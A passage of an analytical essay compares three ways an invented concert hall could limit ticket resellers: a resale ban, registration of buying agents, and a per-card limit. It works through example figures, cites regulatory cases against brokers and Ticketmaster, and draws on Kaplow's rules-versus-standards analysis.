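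kmfm's *Raye says Royal Albert Hall gig sign-up was 'overwhelmed' by ticket touts* adds that the organisers planned to check the list manually. At ten seconds a name, that would take 5,000 hours. Staff with less time than that have to decide which names to look at and what makes one suspicious, so a system meant to avoid case-by-case judgment ends up depending on it.

The calculation also assumed that excluded agents go away, but they could pose as humans. If all 2,600 do so undetected, there are 20,000 visitors again and resellers get 100 tickets, as they did originally. More likely, reputable developers obey the hall's rule and resellers don't. If only the resellers' 1,400 excluded sessions pose as humans, there are 18,800 visitors and resellers get about 106 tickets. Fans are then slightly worse off than they would be without registration.

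So the hall still needs a detector, but it only has to catch about 10% of the disguised sessions to bring the resellers back down to 100 tickets. If it catches 80%, the resellers get about 50. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would also turn away 120 of them.

Registration puts privacy at risk even when it works, because somebody has to store the names. Houghton (2026), in *Live Music Industry News*, mentions a data breach at Ticketmaster's Brazilian subsidiary in the same month as RAYE's presale. The hall could reduce the risk by registering the companies that supply agents instead of their users, but then a reseller could hide among a popular agent's customers.

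### One ticket per payment card

Suppose the hall drops registration and sells one ticket per payment card. The resellers hold 400 cards, so they can buy at most 400 tickets. The limit helps a great deal if their sessions are the fastest and they would otherwise buy all 1,000.

However, the cap achieves nothing if the queue is in random order. The resellers' 2,000 sessions win about 100 places, and the resellers have more than enough cards to pay for them. The hall can fix this by asking for a card at the start and allowing one place in the queue per card. If each fan uses a different card, resellers hold 400 of the 18,400 places and get about 22 tickets.

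Checking cards at the start also helps with visitors who hold seats without paying. On 23 October, more than 90,000 users queued for an extra Garth Brooks concert in Kansas City. His team said most were bots, and Hypebot reports that they held tickets across the floor and lower bowl, so real buyers couldn't get them. The ticket company AXS and the venue shut down the sale, and Brooks cancelled the concert. A limit that applies only at payment comes too late to prevent this. But checking earlier means the hall collects card details from more than 17,000 visitors who leave without a ticket.

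The result depends on the number of cards. If the resellers obtain 2,000, they are back to 100 tickets. Brokers have known how to get large numbers of cards for years. In a complaint under the BOTS Act, the Department of Justice (2021) alleged that one group had used hundreds of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts since 2017, with some cards in the names of invented people.

Making accounts expensive would stop some of this, but the necessary cost varies enormously between concerts. Music Business Worldwide's *Trump targets scalpers* describes the FTC's allegation that Key Investment Group, the broker it also accuses over Taylor Swift tickets, used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen show and made $20,901. That is about $75 an account, so an extra cost of $80 per account would have wiped out the profit. REPS allegedly made about $640 per account on the Beyoncé concert. (Key's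 accounts averaged 5.5 tickets each despite a limit of four, so the limit evidently failed even within single accounts.)

A limit per card does avoid an argument about who counts as one buyer, because the hall only has to count cards. According to Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group*, Key complained that the FTC applies ticket limits to whole companies, which would put most large firms in breach. It would be strange to call it evasion if forty employees of a bank each bought a ticket to the same concert with their own money.

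This simplicity puts families at a disadvantage. Suppose one fan in ten, or 1,800 in all, wants four seats for a family. A family with four cards would have to win four separate places, which happens roughly once in 100,000 attempts, and even then the seats might not be together.

If the hall raises the limit to four, families can buy what they need, but each reseller's card can also buy four. The visitors then want 25,000 tickets in total: 16,200 for fans who want one, 7,200 for families and 1,600 for resellers. On average, resellers get 64 of the 1,000 tickets and 72 families get their four seats. The hall has to decide whether seating 72 families is worth giving resellers another 42 tickets.

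### The rules side by side

| | Ban on buying for resale | Registered agents only | One ticket per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mostly after the sale, sometimes by years | On arrival | On arrival or at payment |
| Evidence needed | Resale listings, linked accounts, internal messages | Proof of identity, and a way to detect unregistered agents | Card numbers, and a way to recognise cards with one owner |
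| Likely false positives | Fans whose plans changed | 1,200 fans with unregistered agents | Families who want four seats |
| Likely false negatives | Resellers who spread their listings | 600 registered reseller sessions, and any that pass as human | Tickets bought with the resellers' 400 cards |
| Ease of evasion | Harder for a large broker than a small one | Easy if registration is cheap | Easy if virtual cards count |
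| Cost to privacy | High for people under investigation | High for agents' users if they register by name | Moderate, but for everyone in the queue |
| Who holds discretion | Investigators and courts | Whoever keeps the register | Whoever sets the limit and grants exceptions |

The last row matters most when the company enforcing the rule also profits from breaches, as the FTC alleges in its suit against Ticketmaster. Axios' *FTC sues Ticketmaster and Live Nation over ticket brokers and fees* (2025) puts the alleged resale fee income at $3.7 billion from 2019 through 2024.

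Unlike the invented hall, which struggles to tell which accounts belong together, Ticketmaster could apparently link them, at least for its biggest brokers. The FTC cites an internal review which found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. It also cites an executive's email that said the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". PYMNTS reports that Ticketmaster had flagged Key and others as early as 2018 but worried about a "serious negative economic impact" if it tightened enforcement.

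Live Nation says the FTC is punishing Ticketmaster for abuse by scalpers (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). A judge has ruled that the case can go ahead (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). If the FTC's allegations are true, a better detector would have changed little, because Ticketmaster had no reason to act on what it knew. A seller with its own resale business should therefore have to let an outsider check how it applies its limits, whichever kind of rule it uses.

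### Deciding before the sale or afterwards

The hall must also decide how much to settle in advance. Kaplow's economic analysis of law, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule, such as "one ticket per card", gets its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as "no unreasonable purchases", gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge decides what was unreasonable.

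In Kaplow's account, rules usually take more work to create than standards, because somebody has to work out the right limit first. Standards are harder to use, because each buyer has to guess what a judge would decide and each judge has to work out the answer. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

Much depends on how often the same question comes up. A precise limit is cheaper overall when

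number of purchases × saving per purchase > extra cost of designing the limit

Suppose a careful limit costs the hall $50,000 more to design than a vague one, but saves $20 each time somebody has to decide whether a purchase was allowed. At 1,000 purchases per sold-out concert, the hall recovers the extra cost during the third concert. But if resellers find a way around the limit each time and the hall has to redesign it for every concert, the hall spends an extra $50,000 per concert to save $20,000.

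On Kaplow's definition, the ban on buying for resale is closer to a rule than a standard, because the hall fixes its content in advance. A fan can easily apply it to herself, since she knows whether she plans to resell. The hall's decision comes late, as it would under a standard, but only because the evidence arrives late. Clearer wording would therefore not solve the hall's problem, though it would help a buyer who didn't know what "unreasonable" meant.

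Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. The hall could allow one ticket per card, or it could allow one for a single person, four for a family and thirty for a school. Both are rules, and the second turns away fewer honest buyers, but it requires the hall to check who is a family.

For the sale, a precise limit is clearly better. The hall makes the same decision thousands of times in a few minutes, it can count the cards used, and a wrong refusal means somebody misses a concert. A precise limit is less suitable for deciding on a penalty of several million dollars, because such cases are rare and varied, a mistake could ruin an honest business, and by then a court can look at resale listings and internal messages that didn't exist or weren't available on the day of the sale.

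### Combining the rules

The hall could allow one ticket per card, or four if the buyer registers, and leave heavy penalties to courts that find a buyer intended to evade the limits for profit. Suppose 80% of families register, resellers register 30% of their cards, and unregistered families settle for one ticket.

| Limit | Resellers' tickets | Families with four seats |
|---|---|---|
| One per card | 22 | Almost none |
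| Four per card | 64 | 72 |
| One per card, four if registered | 33 | 62 |

The combined version seats most of the families that a general limit of four would, and gives resellers about half as many tickets. It is also better for the 1,200 fans with unregistered agents, because they keep their place in the queue. Considering intent only in serious cases protects the family that sells its four tickets when a child falls ill, since nobody has to investigate a sale that small.

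The advantage disappears if registration is cheap enough for the resellers to register all 400 cards. They then get about 67 tickets, slightly more than if the hall had allowed everyone four.

Layering can also favour professionals. A fan who goes to two concerts a year has to learn the limit, register, and perhaps keep proof of why she sold a ticket. A broker spreads the effort of learning the rules over thousands of purchases, and can write them down for its staff, as REPS allegedly did. If the hall adds three checks that each wrongly stop 5% of fans, and the errors are independent, about 14% of fans fail at least one. A reseller who fails tries again with another account. Each check also gives the seller another opportunity to make quiet exceptions for its best customers.

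This is a strong objection to making every buyer pass every check. It is weaker against the combination above, because a fan who ignores registration can still buy one ticket. But it suggests that an extra layer should give honest people a benefit, such as a higher limit, rather than become another condition for getting in.

Critics of layering can also point to a simpler alternative, removing the profit from resale. *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Resale Price Cap* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British government is fast-tracking restrictions on resale and has dropped a promised stage of scrutiny for the draft bill. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) argues that reselling tickets above face value is already an unfair practice under US federal consumer law, and offers model legislation against it.

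If the hall's resellers could charge no more than they paid, they would have little reason to send 2,000 sessions, and the hall wouldn't need to sort its visitors. A fan who fell ill could still get her money back by reselling her ticket. An inspector could read the price on a public listing without knowing why anybody bought the ticket, though some sales would move to private messages and cash. A price cap would do less to stop bots that hold seats to wreck a sale, because the people who run them may not be trying to resell anything.
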